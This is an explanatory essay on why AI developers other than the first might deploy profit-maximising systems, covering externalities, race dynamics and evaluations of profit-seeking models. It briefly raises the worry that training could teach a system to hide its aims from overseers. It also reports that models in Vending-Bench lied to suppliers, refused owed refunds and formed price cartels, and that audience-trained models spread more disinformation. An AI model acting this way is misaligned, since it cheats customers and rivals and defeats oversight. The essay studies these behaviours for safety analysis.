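# After the first advanced AI: why other actors would deploy profit-maximising systems, and what could restrain them

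## What problem remains after the first advanced system is trained?

The deployment problem is the question of when and how to use very powerful AI systems while nobody is sure how safe they are and several parties are close to having one. It differs from the alignment problem, the technical task of building a system that behaves as its designers intend. A company could align its own system and still face the deployment problem, because other companies and governments would keep building theirs. Deployment here means any use of a trained system, whether its owner sells access or runs it internally.

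The first developer to train a system well beyond anything before it (the leader) may have decent grounds for believing the system safe, but its care does not oblige other actors that can later reach the same level (followers) to take the same care. The time a follower needs to reach that level is the leader's lead, which can be short. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published in December 2026 by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones.

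### Karnofsky's minefield

Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, described the dilemma of a company close to developing such a system. If it deploys hastily, it may cause a global disaster itself, but if it waits too long, someone less careful will deploy first. He compared this to a race across a minefield in which every runner wants to be ahead and any single mine is big enough to endanger them all, so even a runner who has found a safe path is still in danger from the others' missteps.

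One difficulty is that danger may be hard to see. Developers penalise bad behaviour in training, and Karnofsky worries that this could teach a system to hide its aims until people can no longer stop it. Making a system behave well enough to sell may then take much less work than making it safe, and a follower could sincerely conclude from a product's good behaviour that it was ready.

His hope is that cautious actors together always have enough power to contain the incautious ones, either by preventing a dangerous deployment or by limiting the damage. He lists several things a cautious leader could do towards that:

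- **Alignment:** go on improving safety methods, which others can then copy.
- **Threat assessment:** measure and demonstrate the danger, for instance by deliberately training a model to show a dangerous behaviour, so that rivals have a reason to slow down.
- **Avoiding races:** strike deals with competitors, from shared safety research up to a merger, within the limits of competition law.
- **Selective information sharing:** spread safety techniques widely but guard the trained parameters, since a thief who has those more or less has the system.
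- **Global monitoring:** help states to notice dangerous projects and stop them.
- **Defensive deployment:** once a system is safe, use it quickly, for example to find and patch security holes before somebody else's system exploits them.

The leader can do much of this alone, but deals require a willing partner, and monitoring requires governments. Karnofsky also doubts that ordinary commercial incentives would produce much of it. Even if safety required only about 10% more effort, he thought the situation would be nerve-wracking, because so many players might build systems without making that extra effort.

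### The argument in five links

The case for worrying about followers needs five claims to hold together:

1. Followers can reach the leader's level.
2. Deployment pays them soon.
3. Their systems are less safe than the leader's.
4. One bad deployment can harm everyone.
5. Nobody can yet stop them.

The worry shrinks if any one of these conditions does not hold. For example, a follower that needs twenty years to catch up leaves plenty of time for laws and treaties, and a follower whose system is as safe as the leader's is only a competitor.

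This argument differs from the one about the race to train a system first. In that race, the reward goes to the winner, and developers are under pressure to cut corners before the system exists. Followers come under pressure afterwards, whether or not they can win, because a company that arrives eight months late can still sell its product. A comfortable lead might let the leader slow down and test more, but it would not reduce the follower's expected revenue. In practice, both pressures operate at once, because each new level of ability has its own first developer while followers are still deploying systems at the level below.

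The followers include rival laboratories, which train their own frontier systems and sell access to them. Other companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and which nobody can recall. According to 80,000 Hours, most of the Chinese developers do this with their best models, and the six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so direct sales are unlikely to be their only motive. States fund projects, protect national companies, or decline to regulate them for fear of another state. Downstream firms build products on systems they rent or download instead of training their own frontier systems, so the first claim holds for them as soon as an upstream developer publishes a model.

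### Who pays for an accident

An externality is a harm that an action causes to people other than the one who decides on it. If an AI system helps criminals shut down a hospital network, its developer may lose customers and pay damages, but the patients bear most of the harm. The safety tax (or alignment tax) is the money, time or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safe. Because a developer bears the whole safety tax but receives only part of the benefit of safety, it will tend to make its systems less safe than everyone else would want.

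"Profit-maximising AI" can mean a system trained or instructed to maximise profit, such as a trading agent with no other goal. It can also mean any system whose owner takes only the precautions that are profitable when deploying it. A medical chatbot that does not itself pursue profit fits this second meaning if the company skipped tests that would not have raised its earnings. The five-link argument depends only on the second meaning, though a system that itself pursues profit may bring additional dangers.

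Partial progress on safety can make society worse off by encouraging incautious deployment, a problem that *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls the "dangerous valley". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that deployment earns the owner 2 and benefits customers by a further 8, and that an accident would cost 100, of which the owner bears 5. The owner deploys if the chance of an accident is below 40%, since 40% of 5 is 2, but society as a whole gains only if the chance is below 10%. If safety research cuts the risk from 50% to 30%, the owner deploys a system it would otherwise have kept off the market, and society's expected result falls from 0 to minus 20. Preventing that loss would take either enough further research to bring the risk down to 10%, or a rule that makes the owner pay for the harm.

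### The prisoner's dilemma, and whether it fits

People in the industry often explain the pressure as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once, without a binding agreement, whether to hold a system back for more testing or deploy it now. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

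| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A deploys** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gets 5 by deploying and 3 by waiting. If B deploys, A gets 1 by deploying and 0 by waiting. Deploying is better for A either way, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both deploy and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by waiting. This happens even though both understand the situation, so warning them about the dangers would not help unless it changed these values.

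Some of the laboratories' own statements fit this picture. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, but that no laboratory could slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field.

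Karnofsky thinks the picture is mostly wrong. In an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he said that too many players do not want to slow down, because they do not believe in the risks or do not mind them. He expected the others to be delighted if Anthropic left the race. Such a developer would put perhaps 4 where the table has 1 for joint deployment. It then prefers a world where everybody deploys to one where everybody waits, so it gains nothing from an agreement to wait. Karnofsky works at Anthropic, and his wife is a co-founder and its president, so this is also a defence of his employer's decision to compete. He was also speaking a year before the petition, and opinion inside the leading companies seems to have moved since. But signatures from employees at those companies are weak evidence of what followers want, which is what matters here.

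*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, attacks from the opposite side. It denies that building pays, at least for anyone who takes the danger seriously. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the size of the loss in a catastrophe, and *p* the chance that the winner's system causes one. Building alone is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, and each side gets 0 if both pause. So if a rival pauses, pausing too is better once *p* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. Above the threshold the game is a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate provided the other does. A treaty then needs verification (a way to check compliance without relying on anyone's word) more than punishment.

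The algebra is right, but two assumptions limit how well it applies to followers. First, the essay assumes that if the first superintelligent system is safe, every later one will be too, which rules out a dangerous system from a follower. In the comments, the author considers the case where a loser's system can also cause a catastrophe, and finds that restraint can then be the best choice whatever the other side does. Second, the essay assumes that the decision-maker shares in the loss *D* and believes in *p*. A chief executive who fears extinction has good reason to count that loss, but one who expects at worst a large data breach at other people's expense does not, so deployment remains profitable for that company.

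### Where the other critics break the chain

Doubts about the first claim are mostly about how firmly it holds. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian accepts that Chinese models trail American ones by months but disputes the common belief that they are about to catch up. Qian attributes that belief to anxiety and to mistaking ambitions for achievements. 80,000 Hours adds that Chinese developers keep up only with American help, above all American chips. If so, whether others can follow the leader depends partly on policy in the leader's country.

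The claim that followers will be less safe is probably the least examined of the five. A commenter under *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* finds it highly implausible that one company will solve alignment in time and whoever overtakes it will not. If the solution mainly requires putting a clever enough AI to work on the problem, the next leader will have one too. That is a fair point about whether the next leader could solve alignment, but it doesn't address whether that leader would be willing to devote the resources. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* suggests narrowing the safety gap by having safe superhuman systems keep producing safety methods and handing them to other developers. Karnofsky likewise told Wiblin that a well-chosen safety measure can achieve a lot while burdening developers very little, so competitors might adopt it without much persuasion.

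Karnofsky also weakens the fourth claim. If safe systems have most of the world's computing power and money, they could detect and counter a dangerous one, and he observes that the side with 90% of the resources usually wins. Whether this holds for AI depends on how hard it is to defend compared with attacking. Ten good security teams can outmatch one gang of hackers, but the same advantage in numbers may not be enough against an engineered virus, because a single successful attack does the damage.

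Two forum posts question the claim that nobody can stop the followers. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) disputes some eighteen reasons people had for dismissing a slowdown out of hand. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* argues that it is far from obvious that worse actors would simply move ahead if a leading company stopped, because stopping would be so strong a warning. This is a guess, though not an unreasonable one. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. That supports the idea that an agreement is possible, but it also implies that none exists yet.

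### If the leader is not careful

We have so far assumed that the first developer is cautious, but the evidence from late 2026 is mixed. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the industry to slow down. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

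Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares nevertheless rose on the news, so investors do not always punish caution. Little can be concluded from this, since the stock had been trading for less than two weeks and the training delay was only six weeks. A leader's share price is also poor evidence of what a follower would lose by waiting.

Even a careful leading company may fail to make the first advanced system safe. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, a reply to Karnofsky, considers an imaginary company that tries hard to be safe and has at least six months before anyone else could deploy a comparable system. One of its two authors gave that company a 25% chance of avoiding an AI-caused existential catastrophe, and the other gave it 56%. These are personal estimates with wide ranges, but they imply a substantial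 chance that the first system causes a catastrophe before anyone else deploys one.

If the leader is careless, restraining the followers would protect the most dangerous developer from competition, and "defensive deployment" would mean spreading an unsafe system faster. Karnofsky warned that any company is likely to be biased towards thinking its own systems safer than other people's. A system that faithfully obeys its owner is also a better tool for an owner who wants to misuse it, which *Safeguarding the Safeguards* calls the bad principal problem. If such an owner also held a decisive strategic advantage (a lead in power large enough to overrule everyone else), a follower with a comparable system might be the only check left.

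## Why would other actors deploy a profit-maximising system?

One reason is that most of the harm from a disaster could fall on people outside the firm. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each month of deployment earns a firm $5 billion and adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster. The firm can lose at most its own value of $1 trillion, while everyone else would lose $100 trillion.

| Each month of deployment | The firm | Everyone else |
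|---|---|---|
| Profit | $5 billion | 0 |
| Loss if the disaster happens | $1 trillion | $100 trillion |
| Expected loss (a thousandth of that) | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Net result on average | +$4 billion | −$100 billion |

Deploying the system benefits the firm but leaves the world as a whole worse off, unless the benefit to customers is enormous. Even if customers gained $50 billion a month, ten times as much as the firm, the world would still be $46 billion a month worse off.

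A profit-maximising firm buys some safety, but only the precautions that save it more than they cost. Suppose a precaution cuts the risk tenfold, saving the firm $0.9 billion a month in expected losses and everyone else $90 billion. The firm will pay a safety tax of $0.5 billion a month for that precaution but not $2 billion, even though other people would gain forty-five times that amount.

Smaller followers have even less to lose. At the same odds, a start-up worth $1 billion faces an expected loss of $1 million a month, so it would deploy for any monthly profit above that.

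### Revenue and the bill for computing power

The hypothetical $5 billion a month is close to a leading company's current revenue, though not its profit. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.7 billion a month, and an operating loss of $567 million, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), which relayed figures from the company's amended prospectus.

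The same prospectus listed about $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the plan works only if revenue keeps growing. For a company of this kind, that means selling more, and probably more capable, systems. The short-term pressure is weaker. Only $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, and Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before its stock listing brought in more. It could therefore afford to hold back a product for several months, though a follower with similar bills and less cash could not.

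Companies are also under pressure to deploy a system because they have already paid to train it by the time they make the decision. Holding it back recovers little of that money and gives up the revenue that was supposed to cover it.

### What investors can and cannot demand

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that the company priced them at $83 and raised more than $107 billion, including a private placement. They closed the first day at $97.17. At the offer price, and counting shares promised to employees, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, roughly twenty-two times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Investors pay that much because they expect growth, so a delay that threatened that growth could cost them far more than the sales lost in the meantime.

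Public shareholders have little power to forbid a pause, however. The seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, so The Tech Portal concludes that public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the Trust. Eleven days after the first trade, Anthropic paused the release of new frontier models. A board answerable to the market might have found that harder. But the voting structure does not remove the founders' own financial interest. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) put their combined holdings at nearly $150 billion.

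OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune that the company would not rush to go public (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). According to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*, he ruled out 2026 in the same interview, citing the work required for safety and alignment. OpenAI had already said in June that some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company". This suggests that its managers expect public shareholders to constrain them, although the statement did not say what those things were.

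Safety may not be the only reason for the delay. Business Today's *Sam Altman rules out OpenAI IPO as AI safety fears mount* reports that in June, when markets were volatile, OpenAI was already considering waiting until 2027. OpenAI could also afford to wait, having raised $122 billion in March.

Private companies also face pressure from investors. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, two sources told Reuters that OpenAI was hurrying to secure investors' commitments before Anthropic listed. One said OpenAI was telling investors that growth had accelerated since it launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI declined to comment. If the source is right, deploying one model helped OpenAI raise money for the next.

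### The advantage of being early

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. A company that would happily wait if it had no competitors may therefore rush its release.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate this motive from the externality. In the model, three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Faster research improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize but also adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, whereas they would take 69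 months under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff.

Gan then removes the two motives one at a time. If full-speed development carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. The order matters because a laboratory that ignores most of the danger also responds more strongly to the prize. Averaging over both orders, Gan attributes 65% of the gap to the contest, or 44% if the full-speed risk is 25%.

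These shares depend heavily on how Gan set up the calculation. Gan assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, then adjusted the strength of the contest until the laboratories in the model did so. At that speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. A laboratory influenced only by impatience and the externality would accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.0075, so Gan attributed the rest to the contest. If real laboratories hurry for some other reason, such as overconfidence, its effect would be attributed to the contest too. The model also includes only the laboratories' own losses. Gan's externality is the harm that each laboratory does to the other two, which leaves out the $100 trillion column in the table above.

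A follower that is too late to gain the advantage of being first can still compete on price. The Paypers reports that OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that more cuts were possible. Lower margins leave a follower less money for precautions that its customers cannot see.

### States that fear falling behind

A government has a stronger reason for caution than a firm does, because more of the harm falls on its own people. Suppose a country would suffer a quarter of the $100 trillion loss. Its expected loss from the deployment in the table would be $25 billion a month, five times the firm's profit. A government that cared only about its own citizens would want to stop the firm, unless they gained a great deal from the product.

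Fear of a rival country can make a government less willing to stop a domestic firm from deploying a profit-maximising system. If the rival will deploy a similar system anyway, stopping the firm removes only part of the danger and may leave the country weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this trade-off between advancing AI at home and imposing safety measures that slow it down. The trade-off is sharpest when a government believes that others are not taking comparable measures, even if that belief is mistaken.

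The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see no straightforward reason to expect such a race. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that when a country regulates the use of AI badly, the resulting accidents happen mostly within its own borders. They compare AI to nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power plants, and local fears of accidents held the nuclear power industry back in many places.

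Their argument covers accidents from civilian uses of AI. They set aside military AI and cyberattacks on other countries, which make up much of what governments worry about. They also say more about adopting AI than developing it, and they accept that American talk of a race with China is mostly about building models. Their comparison with nuclear power works well for a hospital chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for a system that escapes its owner's control and spreads through computer networks abroad.

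### Ten careful actors and one mistake

Actors may deploy a dangerous system even without greed or rivalry. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can take a step that affects the rest. If each acts on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, a problem they call the unilateralist's curse. This happens because the decision effectively falls to the most optimistic person, who is more likely than the others to be mistaken.

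Suppose a system is unsafe, and ten actors each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe and deploying it. The chance that none of them does is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one deploys it. With twenty actors, the chance is about 64%.

This estimate assumes that the ten developers make independent errors. If all ten relied on the same safety test, they would be right or wrong together. The chance of any deployment would be only 5%, but all ten would then deploy at once, and nobody would be left with a safe system or a reason for doubt. Real developers are probably somewhere in between, since they read the same research and use similar methods but test different models. If they shared one judgement half the time and judged independently otherwise, the chance of any deployment would be about 22%. Commercial pressure also correlates their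 errors, because it pushes every developer towards the same convenient conclusion, and it would raise each developer's 5% chance of error.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, points out that the unilateralist's curse assumes rather naive actors. A careful developer would notice that its choice matters only if nobody else deploys. In that case, the others have presumably judged the system dangerous, which gives the developer a reason to distrust its own favourable impression. But if every developer reasons this way and always holds back, the fact that the others haven't deployed is no longer evidence of danger, and the developer again has reason to trust its own impression. The post resolves this circularity by having each developer with a favourable impression deploy only with some probability.

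In the post's example, fifteen people each judge correctly 75% of the time and consider a harmful action as bad as a missed good one. Someone with a favourable impression should act only about 15% of the time. If the action is harmful, the post's formula implies that at least one person would take it about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone followed their first impression. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Thinking it through therefore weakens the curse, but voting works much better, and competing companies do not normally vote on one another's products.

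The post offers some hope that companies already behave this way, citing evidence that firms bidding in American federal auctions allow for the related winner's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, describes this as the tendency of auction winners to pay too much. But a firm that overbids has a strong reason to learn because it loses its own money, whereas a developer that overestimates the safety of its system passes most of the loss to other people.

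Another objection is that deferring to the group can stop good actions as well as bad ones. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity, the advice to go along with what the group would decide. This is a serious problem for a general rule about unpopular ideas, but it matters less for deploying a system that could kill millions of people, because a group that wrongly waits can usually change its mind later.

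### When safety pays

Carelessness can also be expensive for the company responsible. Self-driving cars are probably the best example. Cruise, owned by General Motors, lost permission to operate and had to recall its cars after an accident in 2023 (Fortune, 2024). Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies in the industry, and believe that safety helped cause their success or failure as well as correlating with it. Waymo deployed cautiously and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its notoriously lax self-driving unit, and Tesla faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny.

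Four companies are a small sample, and a regulator took away Cruise's licence. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* lists several crashes caused by faulty software and warns that companies in this industry will cut corners without enough regulation and clear standards. So the example shows that safety can be profitable when somebody has the power to take an unsafe product off the road, but it is weaker evidence about a market without such a regulator.

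Buyers can also provide some discipline. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about fifty applications that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as by estimating the risk of crime or child maltreatment. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods, and a major reason was that complex models are hard to test.

Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a tool from the medical software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests. But one of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Failures like this make buyers cautious, and hospitals, banks and airlines may refuse to buy a careless developer's system until it has a record of working. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore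 expect risky uses to spread slowly, over decades. The same idea lies behind Dario Amodei's hope for a "race to the top", in which customers and employees favour safer companies and rivals have to copy them.

Cautious buyers do not restrain every actor, however. WGCU reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was up 1,300%, and coding tools drove much of that growth. Hospitals may still adopt AI slowly, but a developer can earn billions without waiting for them. A company that uses a system for its own research has no outside buyer to convince. In Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can also cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt technology. Their answer to misuse is to strengthen society's defences, and it relies little on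 slow adoption.

Whether the market rewards safety depends mostly on the kind of harm. The incentive is strongest when accidents are visible, frequent and easy to trace to one company, as with car crashes. Even then, the people harmed need some way to make the company pay. Steamboat explosions and mine collapses were visible, yet Narayanan and Kapoor count both industries among the historical races to the bottom, which ended once regulation made companies bear the costs. Drug companies also compete fiercely, but according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they rarely cut corners on safety because they face strict approval, large damages and cautious insurers, whereas AI buyers struggle to judge safety and liability law for AI is still underdeveloped.

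When disasters are rare, customers and investors can learn almost nothing about a firm's risk from its record. At the 1-in-1,000 monthly risk in the table, a firm has a 94% chance of avoiding a disaster for five years. Its record would then look as clean as that of a competitor that had spent billions removing the risk, and it could charge less. If a disaster causes more damage than the firm is worth, the firm cannot pay for all of it, so liability for the excess does not deter it any further.

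When harm is delayed and scattered, nobody can prove who caused it. Social media is the standard example. Researchers still dispute how much damage its recommendation algorithms do, while TikTok's success has pushed competitors to rely on such algorithms more. An AI system that gradually weakened people's judgement would probably be closer to this case than to a car crash.

### What 272 experts thought

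For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race to build and deploy AI for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems.

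The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments added no new safeguards. Competitive dynamics also tied with two other risks, dangerous capabilities and weapons and cyberattacks, for the highest average severity of the 24 risks, at 3.49 out of 5. Yet when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics did not make the top five. This may be partly because experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, and specialists tend to worry more about the risks they study.

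The 16.6% summarises expert opinion and may be too high, because some of the experts nominated themselves and, as Saeri and colleagues note, specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. A race is also more a cause of other harms than a separate kind of harm. If a hurried release led to a cyberattack, an expert could count it under either heading, so one cannot add the percentages together.

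The experts' ratings of vulnerability fit the calculation at the start of this section quite well. They rated users and the affected public highly or extremely vulnerable to almost every risk, developers somewhat less so, and providers of chips, data and cloud computing least of all. Such providers, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, bought shares in Anthropic's private placement, so some of the investors with the most to gain from rapid deployment may also be among the least exposed to its accidents.

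The experts thought cost-effective safeguards would cut the risk from competitive dynamics to 7%, one of the largest reductions for any of the 24 risks. But this estimate assumes companies and governments adopt the safeguards, and competition is one of the main reasons they might not.

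## What happens when AI systems are set to maximise profit?

An owner who trains or instructs an AI system to maximise profit creates a danger beyond that of skimping on precautions. Harming other people reduces profit only if the firm loses money as a result, for instance through a fine, a lawsuit or a lost sale, so cheating a customer who never finds out costs the firm nothing.

Suppose a retailer's system could make money in these ways (the figures are invented):

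| What the system does | Retailer's profit | Effect on everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans deliveries better | 10 | +5 | +15 |
| Refuses refunds it owes | 14 | −20 | −6 |
| Fixes prices with a rival | 18 | −30 | −12 |

A weak system that finds only the first option is useful to everybody. A stronger one also finds the second, refusing refunds, and a still stronger one finds the third, price-fixing. Each of these two discoveries raises the retailer's profit and lowers the total benefit, although the instruction never changed. If the owner forbids price-fixing, the system goes back to refusing refunds. The owner has to foresee every bad option, which gets harder as the system gets better at finding them.

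A more capable system also finds honest improvements. If better deliveries were worth 20, the system would choose those and leave the customers alone. So the danger depends on how profitable honest methods are compared with the alternatives, and on whether the system keeps to unstated limits. A human manager told to "maximise profit" usually takes this to mean "within the law and common decency". Developers try to train the same understanding into their models, and several experiments have tested how well it holds up.

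### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, to please an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real electronics products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated people with different personalities, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version. A second method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. Finally, GPT-4o checked the models' messages about new items for false claims and other harmful content.

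Harmful content rose in eighteen of the twenty before-and-after comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The largest rise was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation went from 1.7% to 4.8%. With these posts, the trained model won 57.5% of contests against its original version. The trained Llama's sales pitches won about 56% of their contests, and the share containing misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches per thousand. Real people chose the trained Llama's pitches at a similar rate, in 520 of 925 cases.

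The results only partly support the title's suggestion that the models gave up honesty in exchange for success. Qwen's sales pitches became hardly any more persuasive, yet misrepresentation rose by 57% under one method and 40% under the other. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. The abstract sets a 6.3% gain in sales beside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different experiments, and the method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. El and Zou report a strong correlation between success and harm in eight of ten cases, though each case compares just the original model and two trained versions. Rewarding a model for whatever an audience likes seems to make it less honest fairly often, but the extra dishonesty may be a side effect that doesn't always increase sales.

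### A year with a vending machine

An owner can also leave the model as it is and tell it to make money. *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs, gives a model a simulated vending machine to run for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model has to order stock, set prices and negotiate with suppliers, some of them hostile. In a competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

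Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was told to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance" (Manthorpe, *Claude Opus 4.6*, 2026). It turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average and, as Futurism reported, formed a price cartel in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, published on 24 September 2026, gives newer results. The balances below come from models running the business alone, while the price agreements took place in the Arena.

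| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected every cartel, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

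Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and had asked its supplier for a price of $1.00 but failed to get it. It told a second supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price.

Opus 5 behaved worse in the Arena. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it broke eleven truces with competitors, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi, and paid its customers $8.54 in refunds over six games. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later moved towards similar schemes.

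The model that never lied earned the most, so the highest earnings did not depend on misconduct. Refusing to form cartels cannot explain why Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, because a model running the business alone has nobody to form a cartel with. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* described an earlier case in which a model behaved better but earned less. That drop in earnings may also have another cause, since the model used about five times as many reasoning tokens as its predecessor and had to condense its memory more than twice as often. Comparisons between models are weak evidence of how honesty affects any one model's earnings. Measuring that effect would require running the same model with and without permission to lie.

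Successive Claude models have also behaved better and then worse. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed cartels and lied about refunds. Opus 4.8 did neither, apart from some price-fixing. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then found that Fable 5 had returned to negotiating deceptively, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in nine of twelve runs of the company's other business simulations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra dealt honestly, but the later GPT-6 Sol lied. A developer can evidently train a model out of one kind of misconduct, but the misconduct may return in the next model, and a follower that never runs such tests would not find out.

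### How software learns to keep prices high

Price-fixing by software is older than language models, and the programs don't need to communicate to do it. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 18 that week, but a price war follows and each then earns 4 a week. Undercutting therefore earns more than keeping the price high over two weeks (22 against 20), but less over three (26 against 30). So a program that maximises profit over a long enough period, and accounts for the price war, will keep the price high.

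*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learning programs can learn to collude by themselves. The programs set prices in a simulated market, learned by trial and error over hundreds of thousands of rounds, and could not send messages. They earned about 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would make compared with competing firms. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other did the same, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

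The long training was some reassurance, because a real shop cannot afford to set hundreds of thousands of bad prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) removed much of that reassurance. Its GPT-4 agents could already reason about markets, and pairs of them soon set prices above the competitive level, although their instructions never mentioned collusion. Prices were higher when the prompt stressed long-run profit than when it reminded the agents that undercutting a rival sells more. The agents' written plans suggested that they were avoiding price wars.

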